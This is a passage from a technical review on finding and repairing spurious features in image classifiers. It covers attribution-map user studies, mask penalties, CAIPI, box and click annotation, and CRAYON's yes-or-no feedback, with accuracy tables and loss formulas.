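- **Influential training pictures**, a list of the examples that most affected a given prediction. Pictures with the spurious feature moved up the list, but only when the person asked about a test picture that also contained it.

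To avoid having to name a concept, the researchers also tried software that cuts pictures into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. The software isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

#### False alarms

An attribution map can also highlight a feature that the model ignores. To measure this, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for sound models on tagged pictures and compared them with the same ideal map. The resulting score measures how similar the maps are, not what share of reviewers would raise a false alarm. In each cell below, the first number is for a model that relies on the tag and the second is for a sound model.

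| | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The average gap between the two models was about 0.16 on the hand X-rays but only 0.02 on the dog pictures, where the plain gradient maps matched the tag better for the model that ignored it. A person looking at such a map would probably recognise that the tag is irrelevant to the breed, but would often be wrong to conclude that the model used it.

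Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found an even weaker link between what the maps highlight and what the model has learned. They trained three groups of classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs, with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The watermark helped predict the class only for the first group, whose performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance) when the watermark no longer went with the class. But all five mapping methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups, including the models trained without one, and the maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while the training condition explained 3% at most.

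This casts some doubt on a well-known success from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, in which attribution maps highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Clark and colleagues used the same mapping method and settings. Their result means that the map alone was weak evidence that the horse classifier used the watermark, though it may still have done so. They tested only one kind of task, however, and the hand X-rays suggest that maps can sometimes distinguish a classifier that uses such a feature from one that ignores it.

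The mapping methods also disagree with each other. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied three of them to a model that looks for security flaws in code. One method marked a certain function name as evidence for the prediction, another marked it as evidence against, and the third gave it almost no weight. Showing a person several maps of the same example may therefore confuse them as well as inform them.

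Once someone has named a feature that may be spurious, a computer can check it without further reviews by adding the feature to pictures or removing it, and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of check to classify their models. If the feature is easy to add or remove, a reviewer who raises many false alarms is therefore less of a problem than one who misses real faults. Pasting a tag onto an X-ray is simple, but changing a patient's apparent age in one would be much harder.

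#### The blinded study

For the human part of the 2022 paper, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other nothing. Within each group, participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training pictures, or predictions alone. The median ratings were:

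| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model. With a warning, only the participants who saw concept scores rejected it. The warning did not help people who saw only predictions, who still gave the faulty model a 4.

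However, the explanations did affect people who received no warning. Those who saw maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. A rating of 3 would not keep a model out of a hospital, but it might lead a developer to investigate. Participants who saw the training pictures gave both models a 3, so the pictures seem to have made them doubt both. These medians don't show how many people identified the feature, so they can't be used to estimate $d$.

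### The dispute over known and unknown features

Researchers who favour explanations for debugging can cite many spurious features that people have found this way, including the snow, the message headers, the bird feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues found, and the rulers that Pahde and colleagues saw in skin photographs. Adebayo and colleagues reply that explanations have often worked for features that someone already knew or suspected, but seem to fail for unexpected ones.

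The two sides disagree partly because knowing the feature helps people choose which pictures to open and recognise the feature once they do. Choosing pictures affects $p$ in the search formula, and recognising the feature affects $d$. When Adebayo and colleagues measured by computer whether maps reveal an unknown feature, they used only pictures without it, which amounts to setting $p$ to zero. This is realistic for a rare feature, but if a tag is on every X-ray of a class, anyone who opens a few of those X-rays will see it.

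In the husky study, by contrast, the researchers chose pictures that made the snow easy to find, then tested whether the students recognised it. The objection that successful viewers knew what to look for applies less to the students, who did not know the feature in advance, than to the researchers, who knew which pictures to show.

The evidence covers the possible conditions unevenly:

| | Viewer knows the feature | Viewer does not know it |
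|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | Maps and concept directions reveal tags and stripes, but after a warning only people with concept scores reject the model (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) | 25 of 27 students name snow (Ribeiro and colleagues); reviewers find 322 features in ImageNet (Neuhaus and colleagues); people without a warning do not reject the dog model (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) |
| Hard to see | Maps and concept directions miss the blur (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022); clustering separates brightened X-rays (Pahde and colleagues) | None of these studies reports a success |

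Only the top right cell is in dispute. Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewers did not know which features they would find, but they knew to look for something other than the class object. They also saw five pictures of the same thing at once, whereas a person with an attribution map sees one example at a time. So people can recognise a visible feature that nobody has named, at least when they expect a fault and software has gathered the relevant pictures. The case that they can do so from attribution maps of single pictures is much weaker.

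The two sides disagree less about features that are hard to see. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, noted that it could not explain a model that recognises "retro" pictures by their sepia tone, because no single patch is responsible.

Some claims that explanations help people recognise spurious features also rest on experiments without human reviewers. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that a model would use them to predict emotion. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 where chance is 0.5. The researchers say this would reveal the model's reliance on coughs to a developer unaware of it, but they did not test this with listeners. The explanations also gave coughs some importance in a model trained on clean recordings.

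Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, use software to find the pattern for the reviewer. It extracts the sounds behind many predictions and lists what they have in common, such as laughter in a model meant to detect applause. The reviewer then only has to decide whether laughter is a legitimate cue.

### Clearer explanations and harder judgements

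Making an explanation easier to understand does not necessarily make the fault easier to see. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested the effect of adding labels to charts of a biased model, stating the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, but people's perception that the model was biased rose by only 0.22 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, which they did not exactly, a random person with the labels would perceive more bias than a random person without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the labels had no effect.

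Extra information can even hide the fault. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested how crowd workers respond to additional material, such as accuracy statistics, shown next to a discriminatory model's decisions about bar exam candidates. It concludes that such material leads to unjustified support for the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 crowd workers, including one that used huskies and wolves, and reports that people given uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people given none.

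An explanation can also state the fault outright. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used a chart showing how biased a parole model is overall and how much each feature contributes. Pilot participants understood both but struggled with a pop-up note about the consequences. The researchers generated the explanations with random numbers, so the study tests how people respond to a bias they are told about, not whether an explanation method can find one. These three studies of unfair models concern the treatment of people, and the results may not carry over to spurious features such as rulers and plasters.

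### Order effects over a session

The explanations a person reviews first might also affect how they judge later ones. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies with different results. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a model's correct decisions first came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw its errors first trusted it too little. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found no order effect on trust across several sessions, but they relied on self-reported trust. The 2021 study differs from a normal debugging session because participants chose which examples to inspect and couldn't correct the model.

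Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked the area a classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

In the first experiment, 359 people each reviewed 40 pictures, and 60% of the boxes they were shown were correct. Between the first and second halves, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. Participants' own boxes covered an average of 75% to 76% of the true area in all three groups. Coverage varied far more with the difficulty of the picture, from 88% on easy pictures to 62% on difficult ones.

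The order in which people saw the model's errors had its clearest effect on difficult pictures where the model's box was wrong. When people saw most of the errors early, their own boxes overlapped the model's wrong boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Even perfect corrections would have overlapped by 12.5% on average, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. Seeing errors early therefore seems to have made people slightly more willing to overrule the model when they were unsure.

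In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 pictures and believed that the model had learned from their feedback in between. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, but the second session was the same for everyone. In the second session, coverage averaged 78% in all three groups, and coverage on wrong boxes ranged from 68% to 70%. People's overall agreement with the model showed no significant order effect. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that the model has changed.

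For a developer, this means order is a minor concern in short sessions, and shuffling the explanations is an easy precaution. Giving difficult examples more time or a second reviewer would be more useful. But the experiments provide little evidence about long sessions, because 40 pictures at six seconds each take at most four minutes. Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewer worked for about 13 hours in total. Judgements can also take much longer than six seconds. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), 90 participants each judged 60 attribution maps in about an hour, including the instructions.

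The participants in the order experiments also knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like, and 40% of the boxes they saw were wrong. A reviewer searching for a feature that appears in 1% of explanations may see a hundred acceptable explanations before the first faulty one. If the 2021 finding holds there, that long run would make the reviewer more likely to approve the faulty one.

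## Marking irrelevant regions image by image

Once a person has recognised a spurious feature, the developers have to pass that knowledge on to the model. The most detailed form of feedback is a mask, which marks the pixels in one picture that the model should ignore, such as the plaster beside a skin lesion. Masks are slow to make because someone has to trace an outline in each picture. This work is in addition to finding the feature, which has to happen first. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that many repair methods only work after somebody has identified the feature.

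The two main ways developers can use a mask are to add a penalty to the training loss and to train on altered copies of the picture as well as the original. In the overview by Teso and colleagues, both approaches start from the same human feedback, a correction to an attribution map. The difference in human effort therefore depends mostly on how many corrections each approach needs.

### A penalty on masked pixels

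Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the penalty approach. For $N$ examples with $D$ input values each, the masks form a matrix $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if value $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

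The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The second term contains the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ keeps only the masked pixels, and squaring makes positive and negative gradients count equally. The third term is a common penalty on large weights $\theta$. A picture without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so the developers can mask as few pictures as they like.

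Ross and colleagues chose to penalise gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding gradients on relevant ones, because even a relevant pixel should often have a small gradient when the model is confident. Nobody knows in advance how large that gradient ought to be, either.

One training update has four steps:

1. The model predicts the classes of a batch of pictures, and the software computes the prediction loss.
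2. The software computes the input gradient for every pixel.
3. It multiplies the gradients by the masks, squares the results and adds them up.
4. It works out how each weight affects the total loss and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

An invented example with two inputs shows the effect. A bird classifier computes the probability of "waterbird" as $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$, where $x_1$ is the bird's shape and $x_2$ is the water. Its weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, so it relies mainly on the water. For a waterbird on water, with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, it gives $p = 0.953$ and a prediction loss of 0.049. Ordinary training with a step size of 1 would raise both weights by 0.047, because the water, like the bird's shape, raised the probability of the correct answer.

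Now suppose a person masks the water. The input gradient there is $w_2(1-2p) = -1.81$, and with $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ the penalty is 0.066. If we ignore the third term, the update raises the shape weight to 1.034 and lowers the water weight to 1.969. Over many such updates, the model relies more on the shape.

The developers also have to choose $\lambda_1$. They can't simply pick the value with the best validation accuracy if the validation pictures contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal, which needs no extra annotation. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value left the model no better than guessing.

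The researchers' main image test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each picture. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test pictures the shade was random. The network's test accuracy was 96% on ordinary digits but fell to 55% with the squares. When the researchers trained it with masks over the squares, accuracy returned to the ordinary level. They had placed the squares themselves, so they did not need anyone to draw the masks.

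#### How the number of masks depends on training

A second test suggests how many masks the penalty needs. In a set of about 20,000 tiny coloured pictures, two rules predicted the class equally well, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the middle of the top row. Ordinary training consistently produced a model that used the corners. The researchers had to mask the corners in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the set, to make the model use the top row instead. But when they put masked pictures in every training batch, 50 masks were enough.

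With 256 pictures in a batch and 1,000 masks spread at random through the data, an average batch would include about 13 masked pictures. With 50 masks, it would include fewer than one. The 1,000 masks were therefore probably needed more to make masks appear often enough in training than to provide many different ones, and a small change to the software reduced the annotation required by 95%.

The effort also depends on whether the artefact appears in the same place in every example. In another test, Ross and colleagues built a table of tumour measurements and added four columns of flower measurements that happened to predict the label. Marking those four columns once masks every row. A timestamp in a fixed corner of every scan would take just as little effort, but a ruler that can lie anywhere in a skin photograph needs a new mask for each image.

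Ross and colleagues also tried to do without human masks. They trained a model, had software mask the inputs with the largest gradients, and trained another model with the penalty on those inputs. Repeating this gives a series of models that rely on different cues. An expert then chooses among a few models instead of masking thousands of pictures, although judging each model may take many reviews. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy. More repetitions are not always better, since some later models started to use the squares again.

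### Corrections as new training examples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed an algorithm called CAIPI, short for caipirinha, because it uses LIME explanations. It builds on active learning, in which software chooses the examples that a person should label. CAIPI works as follows:

1. The software trains a model on the examples labelled so far.
2. It picks an unlabelled example, typically one that the model is unsure about.
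3. It shows a person the example, the predicted label and a LIME explanation.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the highlighted parts that are irrelevant. If both are right, the person has nothing to correct.
5. For each marked part, the software makes $c$ copies of the example with the same label but with that part changed.
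6. It adds the example and the copies to the training set, and the loop starts again.

If a person marks four patches of water behind a duck and $c$ is 3, the software adds 12 new pictures. Each is labeled "waterbird" but has one patch of water replaced, so the water becomes less useful for predicting the label. This works with any type of model and any explanation method, because only the training data changes.

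The software can replace a marked part with random values, with a chosen alternative, or with the same part of another example from the same class. The last option looks risky for spurious features, because in most other waterbird pictures the replacement patch would also show water.

How CAIPI picks examples may also waste some of the person's time. Teso and Kersting note that active learning tends to choose examples that the model is likely to get wrong, but CAIPI asks for a corrected explanation only when the prediction is right. A model that relies on a spurious feature is often confident and correct on the pictures that contain it, so CAIPI may rarely show those pictures to the person.

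#### The student study

Teso and Kersting ran a user study with 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep-learning course. The students learned the rule that a picture of 3 by 3 black or white pixels is positive if both top corners are white. They then watched a system learn from five labelled pictures. Its first three predictions were wrong and its last two were right.

Each student saw this session three times, once without explanations and twice with the two most important pixels highlighted. In one version, the highlights settled on the top corners from the fourth picture onwards. In the other, they never did. The predictions were the same every time. The numbers of students who answered yes to each question were:

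| | No explanations | Explanations become correct | Explanations stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to test it on ten more pictures? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Wrong explanations made most of the students reject a system whose latest predictions were right. But the students knew the rule and had only nine pixels to look at, so the task was much easier than judging a skin photograph. They also never corrected an explanation, so the study provides evidence about trust but not about how long a correction takes or how often people mark the wrong region.

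#### The simulated corrections

In the paper's other experiments, software simulated the person and always gave complete and correct feedback. One experiment added grey squares, like those on the digits, to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy of every training picture. The penalty from Ross and colleagues reached 85%, and CAIPI exceeded that with more copies per picture.

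Extra copies take no human time, since one mask is enough for all of them. But if people had drawn the masks for the standard training set of 60,000 pictures, it would have taken them 1,000 hours at one minute per mask.

Whether corrections work also depends on whether the model can learn the intended rule. On Ross and colleagues' coloured pictures, simulated corrections had little effect on one type of classifier but clearly steered a second type, which favours rules with few inputs. If a repair fails, adding more masks may not help.

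### How many masks a repair needs

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six repair methods, including Ross and colleagues' penalty and CAIPI's altered copies. They also simulated all the feedback. When they varied the number of masks on the digits and clothing with grey squares, the penalty needed only a few dozen to overcome the squares, and the altered copies needed considerably more.

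A few dozen masks at one minute each would take about an hour or less. The penalty saves human time partly by using more machine time. On the digits, training took 96 seconds without a correction, 178 seconds with altered copies and 492 seconds with the penalty. Both corrections also worked when the researchers introduced them after 50 passes of ordinary training, so a developer can repair an existing model without starting again.

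#### Careless masks

Friedrich and colleagues then tested imperfect masks, covering either half of the grey square or an irrelevant area elsewhere. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each kind of mask added:

| | Penalty, digits | Penalty, clothing | Altered copies, digits | Altered copies, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct masks | +19.9 | +31.1 | +20.0 | +29.4 |
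| Half the square | +19.6 | +24.2 | +6.7 | +3.4 |
| Wrong place | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 | −1.2 |

Incomplete masks worked roughly as well as correct ones for the penalty, but much less well for CAIPI's altered copies. The researchers conclude that they worked nearly as well for all the methods, which overstates the result for the copies. If someone masks only half of the square, the other half remains in every copy, and the model can still use it to get the answer. People therefore need to mask the whole artefact for CAIPI, but can work faster and less carefully for the penalty.

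Misplaced masks are a useful control because they should make no difference. For the two methods in the table, the changes they produced were within the variation between runs. But another method, which penalises importance scores for whole regions, gained 17.8 points on the digits from misplaced masks, almost as much as from correct ones, so its improvement can't have come mainly from the feedback. Without this control, researchers could credit people's work with gains that the training method would have produced anyway.

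#### Results on real plasters

The skin photographs were a harder test, because the plasters in them are real. Ordinary training reached 88.4% accuracy on test pictures without plasters, and none of the six methods improved on that. With the penalty, though, the share of the plaster area that input-gradient attribution maps marked as important fell from 33% to 17%.

Results on a second test set cast doubt on whether this made the model less reliant on plasters. The second set had the same malignant pictures, but its benign pictures contained plasters. Before the repair, accuracy was 4.6 points higher on this set than on the one without plasters, which suggests that the plasters helped the model. With the penalty, accuracy was 6.1 points higher. The benign pictures in the two sets may not be equally difficult, but the comparison gives no sign that the penalty reduced the model's reliance on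 plasters.

Other artefacts may have interfered. After penalising the plasters, Friedrich and colleagues noticed that the maps highlighted dark corners in some pictures, an artefact they had not known about. In the model of human effort, correcting for it means another round of masks and checks.

The attribution map that developers use for the repair is a poor way to check the result. On the digits, the penalty acted on input-gradient maps and reduced the marked share of the grey square to zero on those maps. On LIME maps of the same model, the share fell only from 60% to 32%. Input gradients measure only the model's reaction to very small changes, so the model may still respond when the whole square changes. Testing accuracy on pictures where the feature no longer matches the label is more reliable, though someone may have to find or label those pictures.

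### Boxes around the object

Drawing a box takes less work than drawing an outline, and *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* tested how far this saving can go. Annotators draw the boxes around the object rather than the artefact, and everything outside them counts as irrelevant. Annotators therefore don't have to know which background cue the model relies on, and developers don't have to search for it.

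The method that worked best with boxes, called the Energy loss, measures the share of the attribution map that lies inside them:

$$L_{\text{box}} = -\frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\, a_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} a_{hw}}$$

Here $a_{hw}$ is the positive attribution at row $h$ and column $w$, and $M_{hw}$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The developers add this term to the prediction loss. The term gets smaller as attribution moves into the box, regardless of where in the box it falls. An older alternative, the $L_1$ loss, pushes the model to spread attribution evenly over the box, including any background in the corners.

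This difference affects how carefully people have to draw. When the researchers enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, the results with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those with the $L_1$ loss became clearly worse. Annotators can therefore draw loose boxes quickly if the developers use the Energy loss.

The number of boxes can also be small. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, boxes on 25 pictures (1% of the training set) raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while F1, a measure of classification performance, fell by 0.3 points. A picture can contain several objects that each need a box, but 100 boxes would cost only $3.60 at the crowd price of 3.6 cents per box mentioned earlier.

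Better-placed maps are only indirect evidence of a repair, so the researchers also measured the effect on accuracy with Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture has a background that matches the bird. They again used boxes on 1% of the pictures, or about 48 boxes if the training set is the same size as the standard one. The table shows accuracy in percent for a standard network and a B-cos network, a type designed to produce faithful attribution maps. Both used the Energy loss.

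| | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos network, no boxes | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos network, input-layer maps | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| Standard network, no boxes | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Standard network, input-layer maps | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Standard network, final-layer maps | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |

The paper's main result for worst-group accuracy is the B-cos network's rise from 43.4% to 56.1% on waterbirds on land. But the network did worse on landbirds on water, where accuracy rose by only about 3 points. By the usual definition, which is accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, the boxes improved this network's worst-group accuracy much less than the paper reports.

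The standard network's worst-group accuracy rose 16.5 points when the researchers applied the loss to maps from its final layer. With maps from the input layer, it rose less than 3 points, and accuracy on waterbirds on land fell. Both took the same amount of human work, so a developer who gets a poor result from 48 boxes should try another layer before paying for more. But these averages come from only four runs, and the 56.1% accuracy for landbirds on water had a standard deviation of 7 points.

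Boxes can also make a model rely less on useful context. The researchers found that moving attribution into the boxes generally lowered accuracy somewhat when the test pictures resembled the training pictures. For example, a bicycle is more likely to be in a picture that has a rider, but a model that ignores everything outside the bicycle's box can't use the rider as a clue.

### Clicks and leftover mouse traces

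*Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaced outlines with single clicks. The system shows a person a picture with an attribution map on top. The person left-clicks the centre of a region that the model should use and right-clicks a region that it should ignore. In one example, a model recognises boats by the waves, so the person could left-click the boat and right-click the water. The person doesn't have to mark every relevant region or find the exact edges. The training loss treats each click as the centre of a soft, rounded area.

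The system also chooses which pictures to show. It compares the attribution maps of unlabelled pictures and looks for shared mistakes, so that a person does not have to correct the same mistake repeatedly. After each set of clicks, the system trains the model further, and the person decides whether to continue.

He and colleagues ran a user study that compared clicking with drawing polygon outlines. It also compared having the system select the pictures with a method that did no selection. They conclude that their system repairs models with less time and cost than the usual approach of drawing many polygon masks. Total annotation time is the number of pictures multiplied by the time per picture, so the savings from reducing each one multiply. If each picture took a fifth of the time and the person needed a quarter as many, annotation would take a twentieth of the original time.

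Some location data may take no extra labelling time. When people label pictures by clicking on them or dragging labels onto objects, the software can record the mouse's path. People probably point at or near the object they are labelling, so the path gives a rough idea of where the object is. Developers could use it like a loose box, but they have to start recording before the labelling begins.

The tests of careless annotations only partly support using such traces. An enlarged box still contains the whole object, whereas a mouse trace may cross the background on its way to the next picture. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the penalty barely helped when the masks were in the wrong place, so developers would probably need to keep only the clicks or the places where the mouse paused. A trace can also show roughly where the bird is, but not whether the model relied on the lake or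 the trees, because the person made it without seeing an explanation.

Developers can further reduce how much people have to draw by having the model generate the masks or by asking people for yes-or-no answers instead. Researchers have compared such answers directly with masks.

### Features that a mask cannot isolate

Masks work well only if the spurious feature and the real evidence are in different pixels. Friedrich and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that meet this condition, so their low mask counts apply to grey squares and may not carry over to other features.

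A spurious colour is often in the same pixels as the evidence the model should use. Suppose that most zeros in a set of digits are red and most other digits are white. Masking the digits' pixels would discourage the model from using their shape as well as their colour. A developer could instead mask the green and blue values of every pixel, because red and white digits look the same in the remaining red values. This would fail if the digits were red and green, because their red values also differ.

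A change in brightness affects the whole image, as in the chest X-rays that Pahde and colleagues brightened, so a complete mask would have to cover every pixel. Ross and colleagues note that such a mask encourages small gradients everywhere, which can help a model generalise, but it doesn't indicate that brightness is the problem. The same applies to blur. Gender in the CelebA photographs is hard to mask for a similar reason, because its cues are spread over the face and hair.

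Other artefacts overlap the object, and drawing masks or boxes more carefully would not separate the two. If a ruler lies across a skin lesion, a mask over the ruler also covers part of the lesion. A box around the lesion contains part of the ruler, and the Energy loss lets the model use anything inside the box.

Altered copies can help in some of these cases, if software can change the feature without damaging the evidence for the label. It could recolour the digits at random or vary the brightness of the X-rays. A person would then give one instruction for the whole dataset instead of marking pictures. Removing a ruler from a picture of a lesion is harder, because the software has to generate the skin underneath, and a doctor may need to check that the label is still correct.

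## Yes-or-no judgements of where the model looked

A mask contains a region of the picture and a person's verdict on whether the model should use it. Tracing the region takes most of the time. An attribution map already marks a region, so a person only has to supply the verdict. If the map highlights the lake behind a duck, developers learn roughly as much from a "no" as they would from a mask over the lake.

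As with boxes around the object, the worker doesn't have to know the spurious feature in advance. A worker who checks whether the highlight is on the bird will reject a map that highlights water, a fence or a signature, so the same check can both find the fault and provide the annotation for fixing it.

### Using the questions to choose pictures for masking

An early version of this idea kept the masks but used questions to decide which pictures needed one. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) worked with a model that classified photographs of people as men or women and often relied on nearby objects, such as a bicycle. For each of 750 attribution maps, one annotator judged whether the highlighted area contained enough detail to tell the person's gender and whether it contained unnecessary detail.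 The annotator rejected 232 maps, then drew masks for those pictures and any others that the model had misclassified, 295 in total.

Developers could skip the questions and mask only the misclassified pictures, which took 119 masks here. On 750 test pictures, this raised the share with both a correct prediction and a reasonable map from 40.8% to 60.8%. Using all 295 masks raised it to 69.1%. If each map takes 10 seconds, as the researchers assumed when planning another part of the study, and each mask takes one minute, the full procedure would take seven hours and the 119 masks alone would take two.

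Prediction accuracy rose only slightly, from 82.1% to 82.9%. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so relying on bicycles probably didn't lower a model's score. Three students each judged 3,000 maps to measure whether the maps had improved, so checking the repair took 9,000 judgements, compared with 750 for the repair itself.

### Turning an answer into a training signal

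Lee and colleagues dropped the masks in their method, CRAYON, which is the one they used on the bird classifier at the start of this report. They compute the maps with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse attribution map from one of the network's late layers. Let $M$ be the map from the original model, which stays fixed, and $M'$ the map from the model during the repair. The software scales both so that their highest value is 1. The penalties for a picture whose map the workers accepted or rejected are

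$$L_{\text{yes}} = \sum_{h,w} M'_{hw}\,(1 - M_{hw}) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{no}} = \sum_{h,w} M'_{hw}\, M_{hw}$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the row and column. After a yes, the model pays for attribution outside the old highlight. After a no, it pays for attribution inside it. With $R$ as the set of accepted maps and $I$ as the set of rejected ones, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_{n} L_{\text{pred},n} + \frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{n \in R} L_{\text{yes},n} + \frac{\beta}{|I|}\sum_{n \in I} L_{\text{no},n}$$

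The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, which keeps the model accurate while its attention moves.

Suppose a picture has three patches (bird, lake and trees), the original map gives them 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1, and the workers reject it. If the model doesn't change, the penalty is 1.05. If its attention moves to the bird, so that the map becomes 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.41. If it moves to the trees instead, with a map of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, the penalty is even lower, at 0.34. A no therefore penalises attention to the lake without specifying where attention should go instead. A yes is more specific. If the workers accept a map of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.25 for keeping it, 0.89 for moving to the lake and 1.06 for moving to the trees.

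The results on Waterbirds fit this. Worst-group accuracy was 72.3% with both penalties, 67.4% with only the yes penalty, and 46.6% with only the no penalty. Further training with neither penalty gave 22.5%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Lee and colleagues gave the average yes penalty 50 times the weight of the average no penalty. Still, the results suggest that the method depends on finding enough pictures in which the model already looks at the right thing, since workers would have nothing to accept if it looked at the background in every picture.

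#### What the workers saw

For the study's three datasets, 5,893 Mechanical Turk workers judged maps and image patches. For the birds, each worker saw the original picture, a version with the unimportant areas faded, and a version with the important areas in red. A pilot had shown that the red colouring could hide the content, and that fading was hard to read when the highlighted area was white.

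The wording of the question determines what a yes means. For birds, the researchers included the word "mainly" so that a small overlap would not count. For faces, workers said whether they could tell if the person was smiling. A map that showed both the mouth and the hair would get a yes, even though hair colour was the spurious feature. Gao and colleagues' second question, about unnecessary detail, would have revealed this problem, but workers would have had to give a second answer for every map.

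Lee, Payani and Chau's *CRAYON*, an earlier draft of the same work, also reports that when judging faces, some workers accepted a map if any part of the face was visible, such as the forehead or an ear. In that draft, the researchers therefore showed each map to three workers, and accepted it only if all three said yes and rejected it if two said no.

### Results against masks and boxes

Lee and colleagues compared CRAYON with other repair methods applied to the same starting models. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for telling waterbirds from landbirds and for detecting smiles.

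| Feedback | Birds | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| None (best of seven automatic repairs) | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| Masks, with Ross and colleagues' penalty | 54.0 | 42.2 |
| Masks, best result from three methods | 64.6 | 42.2 |
| Yes or no plus masks (Gao and colleagues) | 60.9 | 41.8 |
| Boxes | 66.4 | 33.3 |
| Yes or no on maps | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Yes or no on units | 69.0 | 69.5 |
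| Yes or no on both | 76.0 | 84.4 |

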